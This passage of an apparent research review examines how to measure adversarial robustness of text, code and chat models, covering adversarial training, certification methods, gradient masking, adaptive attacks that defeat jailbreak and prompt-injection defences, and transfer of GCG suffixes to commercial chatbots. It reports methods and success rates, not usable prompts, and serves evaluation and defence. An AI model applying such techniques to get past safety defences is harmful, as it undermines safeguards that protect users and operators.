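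They also let models abstain when unsure, and trained a series of models, each on the cases that the earlier ones had declined. For one graph network, robustness rose from 52.1% with ordinary training to 57.9% with adversarial training and 67.0% with the full method, while accuracy went from 86.7% to 87.7%. Their measure counts abstaining as robust, so a model that always abstained would score 100%, but the final version answers every question.

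### Robustness to a different attack

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether training against one attack protects against another. They studied models that score text, including rerankers, which order search results, and reward models, which grade a chat model's replies during its training. Such a model clearly fails if an edit lifts an irrelevant passage to first place or a rejected reply above the preferred one, or if inserting an unrelated sentence raises a good text's score.

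The table shows attack success rates after different kinds of training. "Typos" covers random edits to characters and words.

| Training | Reranker: typos | Reranker: HotFlip | Reranker: inserted sentence | Reward model: typos | Reward model: HotFlip | Reward model: inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 94.2% | 97.9% | 21.1% | 93.3% | 95.3% | 2.3% |
| Typos | 75.6% | 95.2% | 23.0% | 67.0% | 88.0% | 1.8% |
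| HotFlip | 85.2% | 88.3% | 21.8% | 73.7% | 68.3% | 2.0% |
| Embedding changes | 91.1% | 97.6% | 20.1% | 89.0% | 92.7% | 2.0% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% | 100% | 0.2% | 85.0% | 92.0% | 0.03% |
| All four | 80.8% | 94.5% | 0.3% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 0.03% |

Training against either typos or HotFlip, which both make small edits, also protected against the other. Protection mostly did not carry over between small edits and inserted sentences. Training the reranker on inserted text almost eliminated its failures on such text but made it slightly easier to defeat with HotFlip. Reward models trained on inserted text, however, also gained some protection against small edits. Training on all four gave the broadest protection, with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy.

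The success rates for small edits stay high because the search could test 256 candidates at each of up to 512 steps. The effect of HotFlip training is clearer in the average number of steps needed to attack the reranker, which rose from 62 to 178. A tester limited to 100 steps would therefore have seen a much larger improvement.

Chat models show a similar pattern. R2D2 helped less against attacks that differ from GCG, such as PAIR, which succeeded on 40% of requests when Xhonneux and colleagues ran it on the R2D2 model. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) note that adversarially trained models can resist an optimised suffix but still comply when the request is translated or put in the past tense. They attribute this to the training search staying close to a fixed set of prompts. They used a second language model to generate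 1,000 new prompts for each harmful reply, kept the 16 that worked best on the model in training, and applied embedding changes to those. This made the models considerably more robust than earlier methods did.

Even a large gain against the training attack may reflect an obstructed search and not fewer failures.

### Interval bounds

A certificate avoids this ambiguity by replacing the search with a proof. An attack can only underestimate the inner maximum in the training formula, while a certificate overestimates it. If the right label still has the highest score under the overestimate, no input in S(x) can change the answer.

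Jia and colleagues did this with interval bound propagation. For each word, they took the embeddings of all its permitted substitutes and recorded the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. These ranges form a box that contains every substitute's embedding. They then computed the range of each unit in the next layer from the ranges of its inputs, and repeated this layer by layer up to the final output.

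Suppose a one-word text can contain word a, with embedding (0, 1), or word b, with embedding (1, 3). The model computes 2u − v from the two coordinates u and v, and answers "negative" when the result is below zero. Both words give −1, so the model is robust to swapping them. But the box around the two embeddings allows any u from 0 to 1 and any v from 1 to 3, so the result can be anywhere from −3 to 1. The proof fails because this range includes positive numbers, which come from points such as (1, 1) that belong to no word.

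Jia and colleagues reduced this slack by training the network to lower both the upper bound and the ordinary loss. They also added a layer that rearranges the embeddings so that the boxes fit more tightly. Without it, they could certify no more than 52.2% of their development reviews. Their method lowered the CNN's ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81% and made training take two to four times as long. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while their genetic attack took over three hours.

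The intervals loosen with each layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that on BERT they become too wide to certify anything.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no access to a model's layers. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes many copies of a text, randomly replaces each word in each copy with one from a list of related words, and has the model classify them. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

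The proof depends on how much the random lists overlap. Suppose a text has two replaceable words. If an attacker swaps the first for any permitted synonym, the new word's list shares at least 90% of its entries with the old one, and for the second word the overlap is at least 80%. Then at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the random copies are common to the original and the attacked text, so the attacker can shift at most 28% of the votes. If the right label starts with 85% of the votes and the only other label has 15%, the worst case is 57% to 43%, and the text is certified. If the right label starts with 75%, the text is not certified, because the worst case is 47% to 53%.

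In general, with q for the largest share of votes that the attacker can shift, the condition is

votes for the right label − votes for the runner-up − 2q > 0

A third word with an overlap of 90% would raise q to about 35%, so the first certificate would fail too. Long reviews can still be certified because many synonyms share exactly the same list, an overlap of 100%. Larger lists increase the overlap but damage the text. With 20 words per list, a smoothed CNN had 88.5% ordinary accuracy on IMDB and 65.6% certified accuracy. With 100 words the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%, and with 1,000 they were 67.5% and 65.1%.

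The method also worked on BERT, reaching a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB. In the same study, an ordinary BERT had 20.1% accuracy under the TextFooler attack. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which must process many copies of every text. It holds with high statistical confidence, not certainty, because the votes come from a sample.

### Certificates for large models

Both proofs rely on a short list of substitutes for each position, so they do not cover an added sentence or a free rewrite. Adversarial suffixes are just as hard to cover, because a box around all 32,000 tokens in a vocabulary would barely constrain the output, and random replacement from all of them would leave no meaningful text to classify.

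Work since 2025 has extended smoothing to larger models, but with a narrower scope or added assumptions. *CluCERT* (2025) describes a way to certify language models against word changes with less computation. The number of samples needed is a serious obstacle. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that smoothing usually requires tens to hundreds of thousands per input. At one second per reply, 100,000 samples would take about 28 hours. The same paper derives how the guarantee weakens with fewer samples.

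For suffixes, the main example is SmoothLLM, which randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the replies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that inserting characters into a GCG suffix, or overwriting a patch of it, cut its success rate to below 1% when 10% of the characters were affected. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) bases a certificate on this fragility, assuming that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k characters of its suffix have changed. That may be true of the suffixes GCG usually finds, but an attacker could search for ones that still work after more changes, so the certificate doesn't cover every string in the allowed set.

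### Why a certificate also depends on the model

Certified accuracy can be low because of the proof method rather than the model. Jia and colleagues trained a CNN with randomly altered reviews, and its certified accuracy was far below its accuracy under attack. Loose bounds may explain part of that gap. The gap is narrow for their provably robust networks, partly because those networks were trained to suit interval bounds. Ranking models by certified accuracy therefore favours those trained for the proof method being used.

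Smoothing has a similar limit. Ye and colleagues show that their bound is the best possible for a method that uses only the vote shares, because some model with the same shares would do as badly as the bound allows. The certificate must account for that worst case, so two smoothed classifiers with the same vote shares on a text get the same result, even if only one would withstand every permitted substitution.

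## Why a failed attack does not show that a model is robust

A low attack success rate can come from a poor search as well as from a robust model. Suppose 10% of test items on one model have a failing input in the allowed set, and an attack finds one for four in five of those items. On a second model, 80% of items have a failing input, and the attack finds one for only one in ten of those. The success rate is 8% on both, but robust accuracy is 90% on the first model and 20% on the second.

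Sometimes an attack searches poorly only because of how it is coded. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) ran 102 attacks on image classifiers and scored each by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved. One attack scored 90.9% with one software library's code and 26% with another's. They attributed such gaps to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

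### Gradient masking

A search can also fail because the model's gradients are misleading. Take a made-up two-label classifier and an input that the attacker can change by an amount δ between 0 and 1. The classifier is wrong when it gives the right label a probability below one half, which means a loss above ln 2 (about 0.69). The table shows the loss on two versions of the classifier.

| Change δ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
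|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on model A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Loss on model B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

On model A the loss rises steadily with δ, while on model B it stays flat until δ is about 0.59 and then jumps. Both models fail on the same inputs. On A the gradient is 1, so an attack that moves by 0.1 times the gradient reaches a failure in six steps. On B the gradient at the start is 0, so the same attack never moves, however many steps it has. Trying ten random values of δ would find a failure on either model more than 99% of the time.

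A gradient-based attack can fail because of gradient masking, where inputs that make the model fail still exist but the gradient gives no useful direction towards them. In real networks, the gradient may also be random or point the wrong way.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine uncertified image-classifier defences that a leading conference had accepted that year, and found that seven relied on masking. Some included a step with no usable gradient, some made random changes to the image or the network, and some ran such a long chain of calculations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

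New attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. When a step had no usable gradient, the attacks ran the defence normally to get its output, but computed the gradient as if a smooth approximation had replaced that step. When the defence was randomised, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

One of the defences replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. The new attack cut this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training kept without the encoding. The weak original attack had probably weakened the training as well as the test, because the model never trained on the inputs that a better attack would have found. Images that fooled a different model had already cut accuracy to 67%, which was a warning sign because an attack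 with full access to the model should reduce accuracy at least as much.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

An adaptive attack is one redesigned to suit the defence being tested. By 2020 nearly all new image defences had been tested with one, up from a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, nevertheless defeated all 13 defences they studied, using only well-known techniques. Developers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without considering what the new one required. Some attacks used a poorly chosen loss, so even a perfect search for the highest loss could have returned an input that the model classified correctly.

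Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defenses. That conclusion is less certain now that AI agents write attack algorithms, as in *Claudini*.

Defences for language models went through the same cycle five years later. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them, most with previously reported attack success rates near zero. Such figures for language-model defences typically came from tests with fixed sets of old attack prompts, or with general-purpose attacks such as GCG, run unmodified and with small budgets. Some of the 12 defences were designed to stop jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model break its own rules, and others to stop prompt injections, in which someone plants instructions in material that the model will read.

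For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they expected to work best and gave it plenty of computation. They chose from a gradient-based search, a genetic search in which a language model suggests the changes, and an attacker model trained with reinforcement learning to write prompts that score well. More than 500 people also tried to break some of the defences by hand in an online competition.

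Most of the success rates were above 90%. Two of the defences only alter the prompt. One marks the text that the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A standard set of injections succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign, the model that an AI-written attack defeated in *Claudini*, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The lowest rate was 71%, for PIGuard, a classifier that screens text for planted instructions. This doesn't show that PIGuard is the most robust of the 12, because the researchers kept each defence's own tests, which differed.

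The new attacks differed from the old ones in method, effort and knowledge of the defence, so the results mostly don't show which of these mattered. The results for one defence, MELON, give a partial answer. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. The genetic search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% with full information, so most of its success didn't depend on knowing the defence.

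Even these searches missed failures. On a selected set of scenarios, the genetic search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded every time. The comparison favours the people because any one person's success counted for the whole group. Nasr and colleagues also checked the successful attacks by hand, because an attack can also fool the model that judges the outputs.

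### Removed failures and hidden failures

*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence designed to obstruct the search for adversarial suffixes. The defender chooses a set of rare tokens as traps, then fine-tunes the model so that suffixes containing them have a lower attack loss than random suffixes but rarely produce a harmful answer. The fine-tuning also alters the gradient so that trap tokens rank highest when an attack such as GCG selects candidate tokens. The model learns to answer trap suffixes with something harmless that isn't a refusal, so an attack that stops when the refusals stop will finish too early. If a suffix succeeds anyway, the trap tokens in it should make the attack detectable.

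Across five attacks on three open models, the average success rate fell from 53% to 1%. (The abstract gives it as below 0.01%, but the results report 0.01 as a share.) The 1% excludes successful attacks that contained a trap token, which made up 109 of the 124 successes. If all 124 came from the same 1,500 attempts, as the counts suggest, the success rate with these attacks included was about 8%. The model still failed on those inputs, so they count against its robustness, even though a company that screens incoming prompts may be satisfied with an attack it can recognise.

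In another test on Qwen-2.5-7B, which assumed that the attacker knew all the traps and avoided them, GCG succeeded on none of 25 requests. A further test with up to 4,000 steps also produced no successes. These results are limited evidence of robustness, because GCG succeeded on only four of 25 requests (16%) even without the defence. Zero out of 25 is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%. The failure with extra steps doesn't show robustness either, because a gradient attack on model B in the earlier example would also stay at zero however many steps it ran.

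Relative to its starting value, GCG's loss fell further on the defended models than on the originals, yet the attack succeeded less often on the defended models. The loss apparently no longer predicted success well, much as in some of the image defences, so an attack with a different loss might do better.

Other results suggest that some failures did disappear. One of the five attacks changes the suffix at random and uses no gradients. It succeeded on about 85% of requests without the defence. With the defence, it succeeded on about 5%, including traceable successes and under the same assumption about the counts. Gradient masking can't explain that drop, although the attack still relies on the altered loss. Suffixes found on the original models, without using the defended ones, also never worked on the defended versions. This result covers only the original models' failures, and new searches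 on the defended models found others, mostly with an attack that relaxes the usual constraints on the reply.

Repeating the adaptive tests on a model where the attack normally works would give better evidence. GCG succeeded on 71% of requests against the undefended Vicuna-13B, so a fall to zero there would be much stronger evidence of robustness. The tests would also need to use several different losses and count every success, traceable or not.

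### How effort changes the result

How much an attack searches can change the conclusion about a model's robustness, even when nobody has tried to obstruct the search. Tamber and colleagues showed this with retrievers, models that find relevant passages for a search query. Their typo attack tries to lift an irrelevant passage to first place, and the table gives its success rates with a small and a large beam search.

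| Search | No adversarial training | Trained against typos |
|---|---|---|
| 64 candidates per step, up to 128 steps | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| 256 candidates per step, up to 512 steps | 99.7% | 78.0% |

Training seems to make attacks almost eight times less likely to succeed when they use the small search, but it cuts their success rate by only about a fifth when they use the large search, which can test 16 times as many candidates.

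Part of the increase occurs because each step can add another edit, which lets the large search move further from the original passage. Training did raise the attack's average from 63 steps to 263, counting failed searches as 512. Some of that rise in steps may reflect real robustness to passages with fewer edits.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether a model is more robust when attacking it takes more computation. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence adds no robustness if it only makes finding a failure take ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues accept that a system can be protected when an attack needs more computation than current technology can supply, as in cryptography, but not when a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could do the work in a day.

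### Checking the search

Carlini and colleagues recommend checks that can expose a poor search. They wrote these checks mainly for images, and some apply to text and code better than others.

| Check | Problem it can reveal | Use on text and code |
|---|---|---|
| Double the number of steps until success stops rising | The search ended too early | Works in the same way, but a stuck search also levels off |
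| Try many thousands of random changes | The search does worse than chance | Most useful when the allowed set is small, as with short lists of names |
| Allow larger changes | The attack is faulty, because its success should rise towards 100% | Works for the number of edits, less well for suffix length, since long suffixes can be harder to search |
| Compare with an attack that uses no gradients | The model masks its gradients | Weak evidence |
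| Attack the model without its defence | The attack doesn't work on anything | Works in the same way |
| Fix the model's random choices | Randomness is hiding failures | Works, for example by making a chat model always choose its most likely token |

Comparing gradient-based attacks with gradient-free ones is a much weaker test for gradient masking on text than on images. On images, an attack that uses gradients should do better because it has more information. On reward models with no adversarial training, however, the gradient-based attack HotFlip succeeded 95.3% of the time, while Tamber and colleagues found that a gradient-free search using replacements from a masked language model succeeded 99.3% of the time in about half as many steps. These models had no added defence that could mask gradients, so the more likely cause is that gradients poorly predict the effect of swapping whole tokens.

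A model can pass checks for masking and still be easy to defeat. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that there was no masking, although the signs miss some cases. Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient".

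### What a defender can reasonably claim

Defenders can reply that nobody can test every conceivable attack. Tamber and colleagues say that testing even all the known ones is not achievable. If an untested attack were always enough to dismiss a result, no experiment could count in a model's favour.

A threat model makes a robustness claim more manageable by specifying what the attacker wants, knows and may change. For a film-review classifier, the claim might be that 80% of a given set of reviews keep the right label under any swaps from a published list of synonyms, even if the attacker has the weights. Others can try to refute this by finding failures on more than 20% of the reviews. Fooling the classifier by adding a sentence would still teach us something useful about it, but Carlini and colleagues would not call this a break, because the claim covers only synonym swaps.

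The threat model shouldn't restrict the attacker to a particular algorithm or an artificially small budget. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. "Robust to GCG with 500 steps" is therefore the result of one test, and gives little evidence of what a different search would find. Du, Fang and colleagues limit their defence to attacks that search for a suffix step by step, which partly restricts the attacker's method.

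## Whether failing inputs transfer between models

A transfer attack takes only one query per input, so it is often the cheapest way to test a commercial model. A transfer table shows the results, with source models in rows and models under test in columns. Each cell gives the share of failing inputs found on the source model that also make the model under test fail. Such tables are fairly rare because, as Xu and colleagues point out, existing test frameworks mostly report one success rate per attack and leave out transfer.

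Take a made-up test in which model A fails on 1,000 of the permitted suffixes and model B fails on 10,000, with 800 suffixes defeating both. If a search picks evenly from the suffixes that defeat its source model, the table is:

| Source model | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 80% |
| B | 8% | 100% |

The diagonal shows direct attacks, where each suffix is tested on its source model. It is 100% here because the example counts only suffixes that defeated their source model. Many papers instead count every suffix the search returned, so their diagonal is the ordinary attack success rate. If that rate is low, the search found few failures that could transfer, and the rest of the row is weak evidence about transfer.

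The other two cells differ by a factor of ten because the 800 suffixes that produce both are most of A's failures but a small part of B's. An asymmetric pair of cells can therefore suggest that one model fails on many more inputs than the other. It doesn't prove this, because real searches don't sample failures evenly. Searches return the failures that are easiest to reach on the source model, which may be more or less likely than others to transfer to another model.

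### The claims of 2023 and 2024

Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2019 that universal attacks, which use one change for many inputs, often transfer across models. In July 2023 Zou and colleagues reported the same for chat models, including the leading commercial ones. They ran GCG on two sizes of Vicuna and in one run added two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. In each run they searched for a single suffix that worked on 25 harmful requests. They then tested the suffixes on 388 new ones.

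| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With the better of two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| With the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for the two GPT models, 87.9% and 53.6%. The last row is a lenient measure because it allows several attempts per request. The PaLM-2 results are also lenient, because the researchers sampled eight replies for each suffix and counted a success if any of them worked. But success rates with a single suffix are well above the rate without one for every model except Claude 2, so some of the suffixes clearly transferred.

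Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was so easy to attack because Vicuna's developers had trained Vicuna on ChatGPT's replies, making it a partial copy of ChatGPT. Earlier work on images had found that attacks transfer better between a model and its copies than between independent models. If so, using Vicuna as the source explains part of the difference in how easily GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 were attacked. They proposed making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to check.

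They also found that a longer search can reduce transfer. In one run of 500 steps, success on models outside the search rose during the first half and then began to fall, while the loss on the source models, Vicuna and Guanaco, levelled off. The later steps were apparently fitting the suffix to peculiarities of the source models.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, April 2024) repeated the searches with the same combinations of source models and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. Its figures are gains over each model's success rate without a suffix. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, the average gain was zero.

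The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4, and they say their results don't contradict the earlier ones. They averaged over three suffixes, while Zou and colleagues mostly reported the best suffix or the share of requests on which any suffix worked. Meade and colleagues also used a less repetitive set of requests, and a judge model called Llama Guard instead of a rule that matches fixed phrases. The papers do disagree about Llama-2-Chat, which Zou and colleagues list among the models their suffixes worked on.

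Meade and colleagues also searched on the safer models themselves, and found no reliable transfer even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat. The evidence is weaker for transfer from the 13-billion version to the 7-billion version, because the suffixes found on the 13-billion version barely worked on that model itself. The direct attack gained only 4 percentage points on average, and two of the three suffixes didn't work on any of the requests used in the search.

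The columns are more informative. Gemma, Llama-2-Chat and Starling had all undergone preference training, which uses comparisons between better and worse replies. The other models had learned to refuse, if at all, by imitating example replies. Across 21 combinations of source models, almost no failing inputs transferred to Llama-2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β, while many transferred to models trained by imitation, such as Koala-7B. Direct attacks also succeeded in fewer steps against the models trained by imitation, so their higher transfer rates probably reflect lower robustness and not just a closer resemblance to the source models.

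The 2025 journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, drops "universal" from the title and describes transfer as "poor and inconsistent", which is a fair summary for GCG on open models. Meade and colleagues put less weight on results from commercial models, because providers may have blocked known suffixes or added filters, which could lower the measured transfer.

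### What predicts transfer

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tried to explain transfer by examining the internal calculations of Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. On each model, they ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests, producing 10,000 suffixes per model.

Their explanation relies on the refusal direction. As a chat model reads a request, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers average these lists over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the refusal direction, which captures how activations typically differ between harmful and harmless requests. Earlier work had found that adding it to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests,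 and that removing it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often.

In a made-up case with two activations, let the refusal direction be (1, 0). A request alone produces (5, 1), and the same request with a suffix produces (2, 3). The three measures are then:

| Measure | What it captures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | How far the request alone lies along the refusal direction | 5 |
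| Suffix push | How much the suffix reduces that | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Orthogonal shift | How far the suffix moves the activations in other directions | 3 − 1 = 2 |

Most of the study concerns transfer between requests on a single model, with 990,000 combinations of a suffix and a new request for each model. On all four models, attacks succeeded more often when the suffix push was larger. With the other measures at their averages, a push one standard deviation larger was associated with odds of success about 3 times as high on Llama 3.2 and about 37 times as high on Llama 2. Requests with higher refusal connectivity were harder to attack on every model except Llama 3.2, where the effect wasn't significant. When the analysis included all three measures, a larger orthogonal shift was associated with more success on two models and less on the other two. Similarity in meaning between two requests made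 little difference.

The suffix push is less useful for forecasting than it appears from these figures, because calculating it requires running the model on the same input whose result it is meant to predict. It describes how a suffix succeeds, and Ball and colleagues found some evidence that it also contributes to that success. When they made the search on Llama 3.2 favour a larger push, success across 40,000 combinations rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings.

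The researchers tested transfer between models only for Llama 3.2 and Qwen, with 9,900 combinations in each direction. Suffixes found on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than suffixes found on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. This fits the made-up example of models A and B, because Qwen was also the model on which suffixes transferred most readily between requests. From Llama 3.2 to Qwen, all three measures had significant effects, much like those within Qwen. From Qwen to Llama 3.2, suffixes succeeded so rarely that none of the measures had a significant effect. The evidence that these measures predict transfer between models therefore comes from one pair of models, in one direction.

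### Attempts to raise transfer

Low transfer can also result from a limitation of the search. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the search objective without changing the models. Average success on models not used in the search rose from 18.4% to 50.3% with Llama-3-8B as the source, and from 20.5% to 49.9% with Llama-2-7B. These figures are averages over three runs, each tested on 200 requests, and the baseline is a slightly adjusted GCG.

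| Source and search | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2-7B | Yi-1.5-9B | Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GCG | 31.5% | 2.2% | 0.3% | 31.5% | 24.0% | 17.8% | 46.8% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, new | 85.2% | 21.0% | 10.7% | 87.5% | 58.8% | 88.2% | 72.2% | 13.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, GCG | 2.5% | 50.8% | 1.0% | 25.3% | 32.3% | 18.7% | 57.3% | 6.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, new | 5.2% | 77.8% | 15.8% | 81.8% | 67.0% | 82.3% | 80.2% | 16.7% |

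Much of the gain in transfer came from better direct attacks. On Llama-3-8B, direct success rose from 31.5% to 85.2%, while average success on the other models stayed close to 59% of the direct rate. With Llama-2-7B as the source, that proportion rose from 40% to 64%, so the new inputs were probably less specific to that model.

Asymmetric transfer rates are hard to interpret, as the two Llama models show. Under the new search, 21.0% of attacks found on Llama-3 worked on Llama-2, while 5.2% of those found on Llama-2 worked on Llama-3. By the reasoning for A and B, Llama-3 should be the more robust model, but the direct attack succeeded more often on Llama-3 (85.2%) than on Llama-2 (77.8%). Llama-3 may have many failing inputs outside the region that a search on Llama-2 tends to cover.

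The source model also isn't always the easiest to defeat. Inputs that GCG found on Llama-3 worked more often on GPT-3.5 (46.8%) than on Llama-3 (31.5%). Individual success rates are noisy, too. The 58.8% for Yi-1.5-9B has a standard deviation of 22.3 points across the three runs, so a single run could have put Yi close to either Vicuna or Llama-2.

Another approach is to search on several source models at once, in the hope that an input that defeats all of them will depend less on any one. When Zou and colleagues added Guanaco to Vicuna, success on Claude 1 rose from 2.6% to 37.6%, but success on GPT-4 fell from 34.5% to 29.1%. *Lookahead-GCG* (2026) reports that researchers had largely abandoned the approach because it gained so little, and attributes the small gains to the search becoming unstable when models' gradients conflict. Its more stable search reached 50.37% success on open models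 and 34.03% on closed ones, with a gain of 11.78% from using several source models. The earlier poor results were therefore at least partly due to the search method, and don't show that models share few failing inputs.

### Transfer between code models

Yefet and colleagues found no significant transfer between small code models, but *Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a great deal among models that match code to written queries. These models turn the query and each code snippet into separate lists of numbers, and a search tool ranks snippets by how similar their numbers are to the query's. The paper's attack renames variables and functions in an unrelated snippet so that it scores as similar to a chosen query, without changing what the code does.

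The source models were CodeT5+, with 110 million parameters, and OASIS, with 1.5 billion. The researchers tested the altered snippets on these two models and on two others, the larger Nomic-embed-code and the closed commercial model Voyage-code-3. The table gives the average rise in similarity score, not the failure rate, multiplied by 100, for 10,000 pairs of a query and a Python snippet. The spread of scores differs between models, so the last row gives the usual gap between a correct snippet and an irrelevant one.

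| Source model | CodeT5+ | OASIS | Nomic-embed-code | Voyage-code-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 38.9 | 18.2 | 39.3 | 27.1 |
| OASIS | 23.2 | 13.7 | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| Usual gap, correct to irrelevant | 33.6 | 21.4 | 39.8 | 33.6 |

Snippets altered on CodeT5+ closed about 99% of this gap on Nomic-embed-code, a model roughly 60 times larger, and 81% on Voyage-code-3. They also raised OASIS's scores more than snippets altered on OASIS itself did (18.2 versus 13.7). The search on OASIS must therefore have missed stronger changes, so running only the direct attack would have overestimated OASIS's robustness.

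How close transfer comes to a direct attack also depends on how many altered snippets the attacker can add. Replacing 10% of the irrelevant snippets for each query with ones altered on CodeT5+ looked about equally effective against both models tested: the share of queries with the correct snippet ranked first fell from 64.0% to 1.2% on CodeT5+ and from 79.4% to 4.4% on Voyage-code-3. In a stricter test, 20 queries shared one collection, with a single altered snippet aimed at each query. The average of 1 divided by the correct snippet's rank, on a scale of 0 to 100, then fell by 38.2 points on CodeT5+ but only 11.9 on OASIS and 14.4 on Nomic-embed-code.

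Chat models were affected as well. They were asked to pick the Python function that matched a description. When two of the wrong candidates were snippets altered to attack CodeT5+, accuracy fell from 96% to 81% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 95% to 79% for Gemini-3.1-Pro.

Wang and colleagues conclude that different tokenisers don't prevent transfer. Their evidence comes from CodeT5+, which has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, while OASIS, Nomic-embed-code and Voyage-code-3 use almost the same tokeniser, with about 152,000 tokens. Tokenisers might still affect how predictable transfer is. For snippets altered on OASIS, the rise on OASIS correlated with the rise on the model under test at 0.85 for Nomic-embed-code and 0.88 for Voyage-code-3, but 0.76 for CodeT5+. Models that share a tokeniser may be alike in other ways too, so this comparison can't isolate the tokeniser's effect.

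The researchers do not establish why the attack transfers, but they suggest that the models may share training data. The attack combines gradients with a preference for names that resemble words in the query. Without gradients, it still raised similarity on Nomic-embed-code by 35.4, or 90% of the full effect. Without the preference for query words, it raised similarity by only 22.7. This test points to a simpler explanation, that most of the transfer comes from all these models' reliance on names when scoring code. The part that depends on CodeT5+'s gradients transfers less well.

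An older table covers models that compare compiled functions, which consist of machine instructions with no variable names. Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *FuncFooler*, inserted instructions that leave a function's behaviour unchanged until a model no longer matched it to its original. They then took the altered functions that had defeated one model and tried them on two others. The figures for functions from one set of standard benchmark programs were:

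| Source model | Asm2Vec | SAFE | jTrans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asm2Vec | – | 47.3% | 46.6% |
| SAFE | 42.6% | – | 55.4% |
| jTrans | 58.6% | 57.1% | – |

The paper is unclear about what these percentages mean. It describes them as the second model's accuracy, so high figures would mean poor transfer, but then cites jTrans's high figures as evidence that its inputs transfer best. Transfer is between about 41% and 59% on either reading, but jTrans is the worst source if the figures are accuracies and the best if they are transfer rates. These rates leave out inputs that failed on the source model, so they are not directly comparable with Zou and colleagues'.

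### What a transfer rate measures

Suppose a third model, C, fails on 10,000 suffixes, as B does, but shares only 100 failures with A. Suffixes found on A would then succeed 80% of the time on B and 10% of the time on C, even though B and C are equally robust. The transfer rate therefore depends on how much a model's failures overlap with those of the source model, as well as on how robust the model is.

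Real tables contain both effects. In *Guiding not Forcing*, inputs found with the new search transfer to the six models other than the two Llamas in the same order of difficulty whichever Llama is the source, with Vicuna the easiest and Gemma the hardest. This suggests that much of the variation comes from the models under test. But the two Llamas are hardly independent sources, and Gemma might rank differently if the source were also a Gemma model. Attacking each model directly would help separate the two effects. If transfer is low but direct attacks often succeed, the low transfer is mainly due to the model's difference from the source. If both rates are low, the model may be robust, or the direct search may have been poor.

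## How a fixed set of failing inputs favours some models

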